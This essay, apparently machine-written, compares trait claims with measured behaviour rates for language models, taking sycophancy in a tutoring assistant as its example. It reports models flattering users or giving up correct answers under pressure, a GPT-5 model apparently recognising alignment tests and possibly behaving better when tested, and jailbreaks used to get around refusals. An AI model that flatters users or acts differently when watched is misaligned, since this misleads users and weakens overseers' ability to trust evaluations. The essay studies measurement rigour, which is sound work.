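# Behavior-rate claims about language models without assuming real traits

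## Trait claims and rate claims

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write new text in reply to a user. Companies build conversational assistants such as ChatGPT on these models. The people who make, buy and regulate the assistants often describe them in words they would use for a person's character, such as honest, cautious or sycophantic. Such a description is a *trait claim*, which attributes to the model a lasting property that shows in its behavior across situations. A *rate claim* is more modest. It gives the probability of a defined behavior on inputs that a tester draws by a stated procedure, with a statistical bound on that probability. Someone who doubts that a language model has any character can still make rate claims. It is partly a philosophical and partly a statistical question what that person can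 learn from them and where the method stops working.

Trait claims about language models come naturally, and developers encourage them. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) observes that developers shape a model's dispositions late in training and publish documents describing the character and values they want it to have, and that users come to expect certain behavior from each model. Researchers have also drawn up psychological profiles of models using questionnaires and tasks meant for people, but according to the paper, these profiles are largely a measurement artifact.

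### Two statements about one assistant

Sycophancy in language models means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candor. Suppose a tutoring company wants to offer its students an assistant. One reviewer says, "It is not sycophantic." Another says, "On 1,000 prompts drawn from this pool, this grader found no case of flattery in place of a correct answer." The pool is a large file of messages in which a student proposes a wrong answer to a factual question and asks whether it is right. A *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as the behavior. Here it is a second language model that works from written instructions.

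When the first reviewer calls the model "sycophantic", the claim extends to conversations that nobody has held. Philosophers call properties like this dispositions, and solubility is a stock example. To call a thing soluble is, roughly, to say that it "would dissolve if put into water", which can be true of a sugar lump that never gets wet. Rudolf Carnap wanted to build scientific language out of observations, so he proposed a rule that avoids the word "would": if a thing is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't determine whether a thing that stays dry is soluble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reports that Carnap accepted this gap but many others found it deeply problematic. The word "sycophantic" also applies to untested cases, such as how the model would respond to a student who argues for ten messages, one who writes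 in Portuguese or one who wants praise for a poem.

Trait words have a second complication, which the encyclopedia illustrates with a fragile glass in packing material. The packed glass does not break when struck. Some philosophers say it is still disposed to break when struck, and the packing masks that disposition. Others say it has lost that disposition and keeps only a narrower one, to break when struck without the packing. An instruction from the tutoring company ("never praise a wrong answer") could act on the assistant as the packing does on the glass. On the masking view, the assistant might then still be sycophantic even though it flatters no student. The first reviewer should tell the company which reading they mean. The second reviewer can avoid the question by listing the instructions under which the assistant ran.

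Because the reviewer's claim is so precise, it doesn't cover essays, which have no single correct answer, or responses that flatter the student and then give the correct answer anyway. It also doesn't explain why the assistant behaved well, so the report alone gives the company no reason to expect the same behavior elsewhere. With people, there is often such a reason. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) cites research finding that human traits consistently guide behavior across contexts, then tests whether the traits that models report about themselves do the same.

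*Trait realism* is the view that a trait exists in the system and causes the behavior researchers use to measure it. A realist who calls the assistant sycophantic means that something in the trained network produces the flattery and would produce it again under other prompts. *Instrumentalism* is the view that trait words only summarize or predict observed behavior and do not refer to a hidden cause. Both are versions of older positions about science in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes instrumentalists as treating talk of unobservable things as a tool for predicting or organizing observations. Realists and instrumentalists disagree about latent variables, the unobserved quantities that a statistical model uses to account for test scores, but both can accept the second reviewer's report. Only the first reviewer needs more evidence than a count.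 Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives the general rule that evidence has to match the ambition of the claim, so a mechanistic explanation needs more evidence than a description of behavior.

### The parts of a rate claim

The statistical core is short. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, a programming language for writing claims of this kind, set it out in three steps. The tester specifies a distribution of prompts and draws *N* of them independently, runs the system on each and counts the *k* responses that show the behavior of interest, then computes from *N* and *k* an interval for the true probability at a chosen level of confidence, such as 95 percent. The *evaluation distribution* is the stated procedure, with its probabilities, by which the tester draws the inputs. In symbols, the behavior rate is

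*p* = Pr[ *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 ],

where *x* is an input from the evaluation distribution, *y* is the response of one version of the model in one environment, and *g* is the grader's decision, 1 if the response counts as the behavior and 0 if it does not. The environment is whatever surrounds the input: the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation) and tools such as web search. Replace any of these and *p* is the probability of a different event. A full rate claim therefore has eight parts.

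| Part | In the running example | A change that yields a different claim |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Flattery in place of a correct answer | Count any flattery, even beside a correct answer |
| Evaluation distribution | Every message in the pool has the same chance at each draw | Draw from requests for comments on essays |
| Environment | The company's tutoring instructions, no tools | Add "always be encouraging" to the instructions |
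| Grader | A second language model with written instructions | Ask three teachers to judge the same responses |
| Model version | The March release | Test the April release, sold under the same name |
| Date | One week in March | Repeat the test in June, after the supplier has changed its servers |
| Sample size | 1,000 prompts | 10 prompts |
| Bound | An upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, on the rate across the pool | A bare count for these 1,000 prompts |

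Published figures change when these parts change, and the behavior is the part readers most easily take for granted. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which follows sycophancy through the stages of a model's training, uses three benchmarks (sets of test questions with a scoring rule), each of which measures a different behavior. The first measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. The second measures how often it mirrors an opinion the user has voiced on philosophy, politics or language technology. The third measures social sycophancy, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes as excessive validation of how users want to see themselves. A model could do well on the first and badly on the others. Even a paper with one general definition may apply it unevenly. *SyPS* (2026) defines a response as sycophantic if it uncritically endorses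 the user's belief or framing, but on one of its datasets it counts any agreement with the user's loaded statement.

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, or when the question is open and the model treats it as settled. *From Preference Data to Personalization* labels every user claim for validity, stakes and openness so that its grader can tell appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement. The tutoring pool handles the problem more crudely, by including only students who are wrong.

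"The sycophancy rate of Llama" has no value until someone specifies how the user pushes, which is part of the evaluation distribution. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) varied the pressure while keeping the models and multiple-choice exam questions the same. In all three models, a wrong opinion that the user pressed over several rounds changed more answers than one the user stated once. Pushback without any content changed 38.6 percent of eligible answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, close to the 32.8 percent for a single stated opinion, but only 0.8 percent from Gemma-2-9B-it. These models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the assistants most people now use. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites work by Kim and Khashabi in which models gave way more readily when a challenge came as conversational feedback than when it came as an evaluation task.

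Writers tend to return to trait language when they compare a model's behavior across environments. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) put 4,950 prompts to 13 models, once as a generic assistant and again under each of 275 personas described in a system prompt. The paper treats the generic condition as establishing the "intrinsic sycophancy rate". Counts alone don't justify that term, though a realist may want to use it. The generic assistant is one more environment, and the counts give no more reason to call the rate in it the model's own than the rate under a persona. Tools raise a similar issue. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI measured factual errors with and without web browsing, because ChatGPT has browsing on by default while many developers who connect to the model directly do not use it.

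Graders make mistakes, and the kinds of mistakes depend on how the grader is built. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* sorts responses into agreement, disagreement and partial agreement by matching keywords, which takes little effort at that scale, and checks the results against manual labels. To measure factual errors in GPT-5's responses, OpenAI used a model with web access as the grader and found that independent human judges agreed with it 75 percent of the time. Staff who inspected the disagreements concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans had. They may well be right, but they worked for the developer, and a rate of 1 percent means little if the grader's mistakes are more common than the behavior. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government evaluators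 from ten jurisdictions recommend that testers validate automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample. Their guidance mostly concerns tests of what models can do and sets aside tests of how likely models are to behave in some way, but the advice also applies to sycophancy. It may be even more important there, because judges can reasonably disagree about what flattery is.

Version and date matter because a model can change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released in late April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night after the release and began to restore the earlier version the next day. Anyone who tested "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" on three days of that week could have tested three different systems. Later that year, OpenAI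 compared the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with the October 3 version. Researchers need the date as well as the version number because suppliers sometimes update a model without announcing it, which is why Lin asks them to record the day of each query. The company that hosts a model may also run it at reduced numerical precision or with a faulty configuration, and a tester who looks only at the totals may not notice.

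A report should give the sample size along with the bound. If a model shows no failures in 1,000 independent draws, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence; with no failures in 10 draws, it is about 26 percent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance across the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the population are wider because they also account for which questions the benchmark's makers happened to pick, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not across the population. The tutoring company cares about the population because it will never see those 1,000 messages again.

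Few published figures include all eight parts, and no general rule requires them to. In January 2026, NIST released voluntary draft guidance for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft describes consistent practice in the field as only beginning to emerge.

### Three questions about failure

Suppose the second reviewer fills in every part. The company can then ask how often the assistant would flatter instead of answering correctly on further messages from the same pool. The company can also ask how often its own students will encounter that behavior next term, or what happens when someone deliberately tries to make the assistant praise a wrong answer. People tend to treat one number as the answer to all three questions.

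Mathematical proof applies to the question about the pool. If the draws were independent and followed the stated procedure, a theorem limits how often the method gives a wrong bound, whatever goes on inside the model. The theorem takes the grader's verdicts as given. It cannot show that "flattery" was the right thing to count, or that the tester drew at random.

The question about next term concerns the *deployment distribution*, the distribution of inputs and circumstances in actual use. Any difference between it and the evaluation distribution is a *distribution shift*. Proof still helps, but only for someone who knows or assumes something about the size of the shift. Otherwise the company needs to run experiments that change one condition and measure the rate again, or observe the assistant at work. OpenAI reported both a test and an observation for sycophancy in GPT-5. On a fixed set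 of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response, the faster GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, a drop of 64 percent. In early trials on live traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. Both measurements showed a drop, which is encouraging, but their agreement is a weaker check on the forecast than it looks, because one figure is a score and the other a prevalence, OpenAI called the live measurement preliminary, and it gave no interval for either.

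Small shifts can also change a model's behavior greatly. Lin cites an experiment in which the accuracy of GPT-4, an older model, on one kind of reasoning puzzle fell from 97.5 percent to zero when an object lay *on* a box instead of *in* it. A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found signs in 14 percent of samples that GPT-5 recognized an evaluation of its alignment, and the firm could not rule out that the model behaved better in its tests than it would in deployment.

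An *adversarially selected input* is one that somebody chooses because of how the model will respond to it, rather than one drawn from a fixed distribution. Suppose one message in a million makes the tutoring assistant praise a wrong answer. A sample of 1,000 will miss that message about 999 times in 1,000, and the bound will still be correct, but an attacker who finds the message can send it every day. Tests with hostile prompts only partly address this problem. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, into requests for disallowed content, and its more deliberate GPT-5 model avoided unsafe output in 99.5 percent of the cases about non-violent crime. That rate applies to jailbreaks already in circulation and doesn't limit how often a new one could succeed.

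Conceptual argument can settle whether a person who gives up the assumption of real traits can still justifiably expect anything of untested cases, and on what grounds, but it supplies no frequencies for any of these questions. Incident reports can show that a behavior occurs, but not how often. One authentic transcript of the assistant praising a wrong answer is enough to refute "it never does that", but calculating a rate also requires counting the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

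## Conceptual arguments about what remains without realism

Psychologists argued about whether traits are real long before anyone tested a language model, and most of the arguments about language models come from that dispute. It centers on latent variables in statistical models of test scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The theoretical status of latent variables* (2003), argued that anyone who uses these statistical models must, to be consistent, treat the variables as real. If they are right, a reviewer who fits such a model to an assistant's test results and then calls the assistant "not sycophantic" is committed to a claim about something beyond the results. It is less clear whether the argument applies to a reviewer who only reports a rate.

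### Why latent variable models seem to need real traits

Suppose psychologists give many people a questionnaire about dominance, with items such as "I would make a good military leader". In the simplest model,

*E*(*U*ᵢⱼ) = *β*ⱼ + *α*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ,

where *E*(*U*ᵢⱼ) is the expected response of person *i* to item *j*, *θ*ᵢ is the person's position on the latent variable, *β*ⱼ is a constant for the item, and *α*ⱼ sets how steeply responses to the item rise with *θ*. Nobody observes *θ*, so nobody can check the equation one item at a time. The psychologists can check it across items, because the model implies that responses to different items are statistically independent among people with the same *θ*. To estimate *θ* for one person, they usually compute a weighted sum of that person's answers.

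In his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, which contains a slightly adapted version of the article, Borsboom asks what connects this weighted sum with the *θ* in the equation. Operationalists answer that the trait is just the score, which means that every test has its own trait. In a test with items *j*, *k* and *l*, the score on *j* and *k* is a different quantity from the score on *k* and *l*, so an operationalist cannot state the hypothesis that all three items measure the same thing. Testers rely on that hypothesis whenever they give people different questions and place the results on one scale.

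Instrumentalists say *θ* is a tool for predicting or condensing data. Borsboom objects that they can't explain why the tool predicts well and have no principled reason to weight the items as the model prescribes. The objection about weights is fair against someone who uses the model while rejecting its assumptions. It doesn't apply to rate claims, because their weights come from the evaluation distribution the tester chose and wrote down.

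Psychologists assume that dominance affects how people answer the questionnaire, so they regress the answers on the trait. Social scientists who study socioeconomic status do the reverse and combine income, education and neighborhood into an index. A raise changes a person's status, but the status didn't cause the raise. Borsboom sees no prior reason to prefer the psychologists' model, and thinks the choice reflects their belief that the trait comes first. A rate of flattery is like socioeconomic status in this respect, because it is calculated from a language model's replies and doesn't cause them.

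The argument from error is harder for the instrumentalist to avoid. Suppose a test places John above Jane in intelligence. Under the theory behind the test, Jane may really be higher, and the theory can even give the probability of such a mistake. Borsboom concludes that there must be a true order for the test to get wrong. The same reasoning applies to the reviewer who found no flattery in 1,000 draws. The reviewer admits that the true rate may be above zero, and so accepts that there is a true rate. This is realism of a sort, but a claim about the rate is true or false because of how the assistant would respond across the pool, and the reviewer can get closer to the true rate by running more of the pool. The responses need not have a hidden cause. *Latent variable theory* (2008) treats the difference between observed and latent variables as purely one of knowledge, so that a variable is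 latent when the inference to it from the data could be mistaken. An instrumentalist can accept that the rate across the pool is latent in that thin sense.

Borsboom argues that, to be consistent, psychologists who use latent variable models must treat the traits in them as real, but he doesn't claim that a good fit proves a trait exists. He cites a demonstration that a series of coin tosses, scored like answers to test items, fits a standard latent variable model perfectly. He also cites a proof that a model with five continuous traits reproduces the same means and covariances as a model with six types of people, so those statistics can't distinguish the "Big Five" traits of personality research from a "Big Six" typology. Borsboom grants that someone may yet find a coherent reading of the models that doesn't require real traits.

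### A cause of differences may be absent from the individual

Even if traits are real, Borsboom's article gives them a smaller role than the word "trait" suggests. According to Borsboom, differences in intelligence between people can cause differences in their scores, but it doesn't follow that Einstein's intelligence caused Einstein's answers. A cause has to vary along with its effect, and the standard model treats one person's level of intelligence as a constant. Borsboom thinks that saying Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent only implicitly compares him with other people.

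Borsboom follows Einstein through a test item that asks for the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Einstein reads the numbers, recalls how addition works, tries several rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence. Height, in contrast, works the same way within and between people. Einstein could reach the upper shelves of a library if he wore platform shoes, and a taller person could reach them in his place. Nobody has shown that most psychological traits work this way. In simulations that Borsboom cites, Molenaar and colleagues gave individual subjects different numbers of latent variables, and a model with only one or two still had an excellent fit in the population.

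The same gap would exist in a comparison of language models. Suppose researchers put twenty models through ten sycophancy tests and find that one factor accounts for which models score high. They would have learned something about how the models differ without showing that something called sycophancy operates inside any of them. One model might score high because its training rewarded agreement, and another because it can't work out the answer and defaults to the student's.

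Borsboom (2015) describes Weinberger's objection to so wide a gap. Weinberger works within Judea Pearl's formal theory of causation, in which a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one subpopulation. He infers that a latent variable must support claims about what would have happened for at least one individual. If this is correct, the trait must have a causal effect in at least one individual, but a tutoring company still couldn't tell from the argument whether its own assistant is such an individual.

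Language models remove one obstacle that has troubled theorists of human testing. To make sense of one person's probability of answering a question correctly, theorists imagine asking the person repeatedly and wiping their memory each time. Borsboom notes that because nobody can do this, nobody can test whether a statistical model of a population also holds within each person. Testers can come close with a language model by sending one version the same message thousands of times in fresh conversations, as long as nothing carries over between them. They can also vary the instructions and see whether behaviors that correlate across models also correlate within one. Realists about sycophancy can therefore gather evidence in a way that realists about intelligence mostly cannot.

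### Weaker commitments

Hood (2013) accepts part of Borsboom's argument and rejects the rest. Peterson describes and criticizes Hood's position in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*. Hood argues that researchers can test the hypothesis that a trait causes certain answers without believing that the trait exists. They only have to believe that evidence could in principle justify such a hypothesis, since otherwise the test would be pointless. Hood calls this minimal epistemic realism. But Hood still requires people who estimate an individual's ability to believe that the ability exists.

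Peterson thinks that even the minimal version requires too much. In Peterson's view, researchers who accept a model need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with the observations. The main example uses 1,200 people's answers to twelve questions about their needs at work. One rule for interpreting the results keeps all twelve questions, and another keeps only six. The resulting models each have three factors and pass the usual tests of fit, scoring 0.946 and 0.998 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.9 is acceptable. Peterson says the two models cannot both be true, so a researcher who took good fit as a reason to believe a model is true would have to believe that one of them was both true and false.

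The example is weaker than Peterson suggests. If a factor model holds for twelve questions, a smaller one holds for any six of them, so the models conflict only if someone adds a claim about the discarded questions. A realist can also deny that good fit is enough to justify belief. But Peterson shows that a researcher can choose, test and use a latent variable model while withholding judgment about the trait.

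*In Praise of Pluralism* (Kane, 2006), a comment on a later essay by Borsboom, focuses more on what researchers do with a score than on what they believe. Kane accepts a hidden cause as one legitimate interpretation among several, but objects to defining intelligence narrowly, as the score on some test, and then interpreting the score with everything the word ordinarily implies. The tutoring company would do this if it found no flattery of wrong answers in one pool and then advertised an assistant that "is not sycophantic". Kane's remedy is to state each inference from the score and give evidence for it. Whether some unspecified attribute caused the scores hardly matters until someone uses that cause to justify a prediction about other tasks or settings, and Kane would then have them examine the prediction itself.

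Instrumentalists do give up the ability to say that a pool measures sycophancy badly. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* argues that the idea of a method effect, an influence of the measuring procedure on the result, is incoherent if the attribute doesn't exist apart from the procedure. Since a model's sycophancy rate depends on how the user pushes, a realist can ask which kind of pressure gives the truest reading of the trait. For an instrumentalist, there are only different rates under different kinds of pressure. The instrumentalist can still say that a grader misapplied its instructions, or that a pool is a poor guide to what students will write.

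### Dispositions as summaries of conduct

Some psychologists had already built an account of personality on counts alone. In *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, Buss and Craik (1983) treat a disposition as a summary of how often someone has acted in certain ways. "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period Mary performed many arrogant acts compared with a norm. The summary doesn't explain those acts, and Buss and Craik treat explaining them as a separate task. They draw a comparison with brittle glass, which shatters because of its molecular structure. Similarly, they would look to genes or social roles to explain why a dominant person takes charge after an accident.

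This account still allows forecasts. If one person performs more dominant acts in a week than another, Buss and Craik expect the difference to continue, much as an insurer expects drivers with many past accidents to have more. Past frequencies predict future frequencies over a similar stretch of time, but single acts remain hard to predict. Similarly, the tutoring company can use a behavior rate to estimate how many flattering replies to expect in another large sample, but it can infer very little about the reply to the next student.

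Buss and Craik also found that people don't agree closely on which acts belong to a disposition. They asked students to name acts that showed a disposition such as dominance, then had judges rate how good an example each act was. The judges rated forbidding someone to leave the room among the best examples of dominance and walking ahead of everybody else among the worst. The ratings were mostly reliable when averaged over a panel, but the average agreement between individual judges was much lower, at 0.44 for quarrelsomeness and 0.12 for agreeableness. A tester who asks a single grader whether a response is "sycophantic" is likely to face a similar problem, which is a reason to have the grader look for something narrower, such as praise for a wrong answer.

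What the act frequency approach lacks is a defined domain. A week in someone's life isn't a random sample of anything, and people partly choose the situations they get into. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological testing, fills this gap. A tester first defines a universe of admissible observations: all the combinations of question, rater and occasion that would serve the purpose equally well. The *universe score* is the average over that whole universe,

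*μ* = *E*(*X*),

where *X* is the score on an observation drawn from it. A behavior rate is a universe score in which every observation is 0 or 1 and the evaluation distribution supplies the probabilities. The theory also divides the variation in scores among its sources. If most of the uncertainty about the tutoring assistant came from disagreement among graders, then a second grader would help more than another 1,000 messages. None of this requires a hidden cause, because an average of this kind exists whatever produced the scores.

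In 1989, Jack Block criticized studies using the act frequency approach for relying on what people remembered doing, although the theory was about observed acts. This criticism matters little for tests of a language model, because the tester can record every response. Block also argued that an act taken out of context may not have a definite meaning. For example, Buss and Craik list taking the back seat of a car as a marginal example of submissiveness, but it might equally be politeness or a wish to sleep. This second criticism partly applies to language models, because a grader who reads the whole conversation may still be unable to tell whether "great question!" is flattery or routine courtesy. The objection that a summary of behavior explains nothing applies equally to models and people, and Buss and Craik accept it.

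The philosopher John Doris took a position between broad traits and bare summaries in *Lack of Character* (2002). He read the experiments of social psychology as evidence against broad traits such as honesty or courage, but allowed that people may have narrow traits tied to particular kinds of situation. A narrow trait for the tutoring assistant might be "does not praise wrong factual answers from students under these instructions". A rate claim could use similar wording, but the trait claim also attributes a stable tendency that should appear in any situation of the same kind, including those outside the pool, so applying it requires deciding which situations are of the same kind.

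### The choice of reference class

The same decision causes trouble for anyone who uses a rate. Suppose 90 percent of the messages in the tutoring pool are in English and 10 percent are in Portuguese, and the assistant flatters on 0.1 percent of the English messages and 5 percent of the Portuguese ones. Its rate across the pool is then 0.59 percent. A student now writes in Portuguese and has already argued with the assistant for ten messages. An evaluator could put the chance of flattery at 0.59 percent, at 5 percent, or at whatever the rate is for long arguments in Portuguese. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Critics often raise it against people who define probability as frequency, but Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of it also affect the other main interpretations.

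A rate claim avoids part of the problem by naming its class. "0.59 percent across this pool" is true or false even though other classes have different rates. The problem returns when the company has to choose which rate to base a decision on. Narrower classes seem more relevant, but they contain fewer observations. If only 100 of the 1,000 sampled messages were in Portuguese and the assistant flattered on none of them, the upper limit for Portuguese at 95 percent confidence would be about 3 percent. That is ten times the limit for the whole pool when none of the 1,000 messages produces flattery. Statistics can show how much precision is lost by using a narrower class, but the company has to decide which differences between students matter.

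Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a hiring system's average accuracy can't show whether past employees' records apply to a particular applicant. The applicant may resemble those employees in every recorded respect but differ in something nobody recorded. An employer who relies on the records therefore owes the applicant a reason why those employees are the right comparison.

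They also raise an objection specific to conversation with language models. A tester can define a probability distribution over all possible inputs, but that doesn't show that future users' messages will follow it. What a user writes next depends partly on what the model has just written, and on the interface and the task. A tutoring assistant that corrects students bluntly may provoke more arguments than one that corrects them gently, so messages collected before its release could misrepresent later ones. Mukundan and colleagues allow that a narrow, well-defined workflow may justify a distribution. In other cases, they recommend testing scenarios and making more limited claims.

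This objection to rate claims is correct. Writing down the distribution gives the number a definite meaning, but it doesn't show that next term's students will resemble the pool. A reviewer who infers a trait from the same pool has the same problem, because that inference must also apply to students the pool may not represent.

### Prediction without a cause

Realists can answer that a real trait would support predictions about new situations, which a record of past behavior cannot do by itself. Borsboom's example is the *Titanic*, which rusted at the bottom of the sea because it was made of iron. This explanation works because all iron things undergo the same process there, and someone who knows this can predict the condition of an iron wreck that no diver has visited. If the assistant's flattery had an equally uniform cause, a realist could predict how the assistant would respond to essays,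 to poems or to students who argue for an hour.

The instrumentalist has a good reply for cases inside the pool. If the assistant flattered in 1 percent of the pool's messages, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no flattery only about 4 times in 100,000. A reviewer who finds none therefore has strong grounds to reject a rate that high. Those grounds come from the random sampling, so they would be just as strong if every instance of flattery had a different cause. Pollsters reason in the same way about voters without a theory of why people vote as they do.

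The reply applies only to the pool of messages from which the sample was drawn. Essays had no chance of selection, so the sample supports no conclusion about them. To extend the rate to essays, the instrumentalist must also assume that they resemble factual questions in whatever affects flattery, or at least that the difference could change the rate only by a limited amount. Random sampling can't justify that assumption. A track record might, if rates measured on some kinds of message had regularly predicted rates on other kinds. But such a record helps least with kinds of change that have never happened before.

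This gives the realist an argument, but a weaker one than the *Titanic* example suggests. The prediction about the wreck depends on knowing how iron rusts, and someone who knew only that the ship had a "rusting trait" could not predict much. Borsboom doubts that psychological traits usually refer to one uniform process. He describes two equally intelligent people who fail the same item, one because of trouble remembering patterns and the other because of trouble imagining rotated shapes. Kane likewise argues that putting a trait label on a scale does not justify concluding that its results will generalize to new contexts. Experiments are needed to determine whether scores on trait tests predict a language model's behavior elsewhere.

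Drawing on Pearl and Bareinboim's work on carrying experimental findings from one setting to another, Mukundan and colleagues say that a better-founded extension requires researchers to state how the settings differ and which causal relations stay the same. A realist who could do this for flattery, with evidence about what produces it and under which conditions, would have better grounds for prediction than any count could provide. But Mukundan and colleagues also point out that forecasts within a specified setting don't require causal knowledge, although explanations and interventions do. A company that only wants to know how often to expect flattery on more messages from the same pool doesn't need to know the cause. If it wants to reduce the flattery by rewriting the instructions, it has to learn what the change would do.

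### One set of observations, many explanations

Behavioral counts are a poor route to that causal knowledge. Mukundan and colleagues show why with a short argument. Let *o* stand for everything a tester observes and *z* for a hidden attribute. The observations have some distribution *p*(*o*). A theory about the hidden attribute adds a rule *q*(*z* | *o*), which gives the probability of each hidden state for each possible observation. Together they form a joint distribution,

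*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) *q*(*z* | *o*).

Summing this over all values of *z* gives *p*(*o*) for any *q*. If there are at least two possible hidden states and nothing restricts *q*, infinitely many theories imply exactly the same observations. Statisticians say the hidden attribute is not identifiable.

Suppose the tutoring assistant flatters on 5 percent of the pool. One theory attributes every case to a tendency to seek approval, another attributes every case to ignorance of the right answer, and others mix the two in any proportion. All of them imply a rate of 5 percent, so a million more draws would make the estimate of the rate more precise but wouldn't favor any of the theories. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, where the case count depends on how many people are infected and what share of infections doctors detect. A count of 1,000 cases could mean 10,000 infections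 with one in ten detected, or 2,000 with half detected.

A theory of flattery doesn't have to include a single hidden cause. *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* describes network analysis, which treats a psychological attribute as a system of components that affect one another, with no common cause. Praise, hedging and giving way under pressure might occur together in a conversation because each makes the others more likely. A tester who only counted these behaviors could easily mistake such a system for the effect of one trait.

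The argument is a strong reason not to infer a trait from a rate, but it doesn't show that traits are unreal. Infections exist even though case counts alone can't establish how many there are. Mukundan and colleagues say that justified restrictions or new kinds of evidence can settle some of what the original observations left open. In the tutoring case, a tester could ask the assistant each factual question without any student's answer attached. Correct answers would make ignorance a much less plausible explanation for the flattery. Researchers could also alter parts of the network and see whether the flattery changed. Each new kind of evidence reduces the number of plausible rival theories but doesn't eliminate them all. The rate claim is unaffected because it concerns only how the observations are distributed, which is the same under every theory.

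### Human constructs in tests of language models

Researchers who test language models have begun to argue about *construct validity*, the question of whether a test measures what its name suggests. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts from psychology. On Borsboom's causal account, the attribute being tested must exist and cause the differences in scores. On the inferential account of Messick and Kane, researchers must justify each conclusion they draw from a score. On the older account of Cronbach and Meehl, an attribute gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations with other attributes and with observable results. For example, a test of reasoning should correlate with tests of working memory about as strongly as the theory predicts.

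Freiesleben rejects the causal account for language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or morality, as opposed to behaving like a person who has them. The most promising evidence for a realist comes from mechanistic interpretability, research that traces a model's behavior to parts of its network. Freiesleben notes that this research has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow matters, such as a particular place or the addition of numbers, though later findings could overturn that assessment. He does not think researchers should stop attributing capabilities to models altogether, because such language helps people describe and predict what models do, which is the same reason an instrumentalist would give.

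Freiesleben prefers the nomological account and proposes starting from networks that psychologists built for people. For reasoning, this means the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human cognitive abilities in a hierarchy from narrow tasks to a general factor. Freiesleben admits that transferring such a theory to language models is a substantial assumption and expects that the network may have to change. The argument for starting from a human network is that readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, so the technical meaning should stay close to it.

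Other recent work traces the problem to that human sense. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* gives a reason not to assume that a questionnaire designed for people measures the same attribute in a model, and *The Personality Illusion* treats the connection between reported traits and behavior as something to test. Lin argues that more ambitious claims need stronger evidence, so researchers may apply human constructs to models if they have the evidence to support them. Mukundan and colleagues argue similarly and warn that several indicators may agree only because they share the same bias. Their example of a well-supported construct comes from software that detects a disease of the retina in photographs, where doctors have defined the condition and its signs are visible in the image. "Praises a wrong answer" is closer to that example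 than "sycophantic" is, because it is easier to define and to observe in a model's output.

The disagreement is partly about what researchers should do first. Freiesleben would start by borrowing the human network and revise it as results come in. This is reasonable for studying reasoning, where psychologists have a well-developed theory and researchers can run many benchmarks on the same model at little cost. It is riskier for honesty or sycophancy. Borsboom cites studies in which the five personality factors that describe differences between people failed to match the patterns within individuals over time. Researchers who borrowed that structure for a single assistant would be assuming that it carries over from people to language models and that it holds within an individual. Those studies give reason to doubt the second assumption even for people.

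## Proofs about the distribution that was sampled

After 1,000 independent draws with no flattery, the second reviewer has strong grounds to reject a flattery rate of 1 percent or more. The same reasoning gives an exact upper limit on the rate.

### The limit after 1,000 clean draws

Let *p* be the true rate across the pool. Each draw avoids flattery with probability 1 − *p*, and since the draws are independent, all 1,000 avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^1000. If *p* were 0.1 percent, a clean sample would occur 37 percent of the time, so it would be no surprise. If *p* were 0.5 percent, it would occur 0.7 percent of the time. The reviewer finds the rate at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

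(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0030.

Any rate above 0.30 percent would give a clean sample less than one time in twenty. The reviewer therefore reports 0.30 percent as the upper limit with 95 percent confidence. This is a special case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. With *x* failures in *n* draws, the upper limit is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) = 0.05, summed from *k* = 0 to *x*,

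where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* draws out of *n*. The left side is the probability of *x* failures or fewer.

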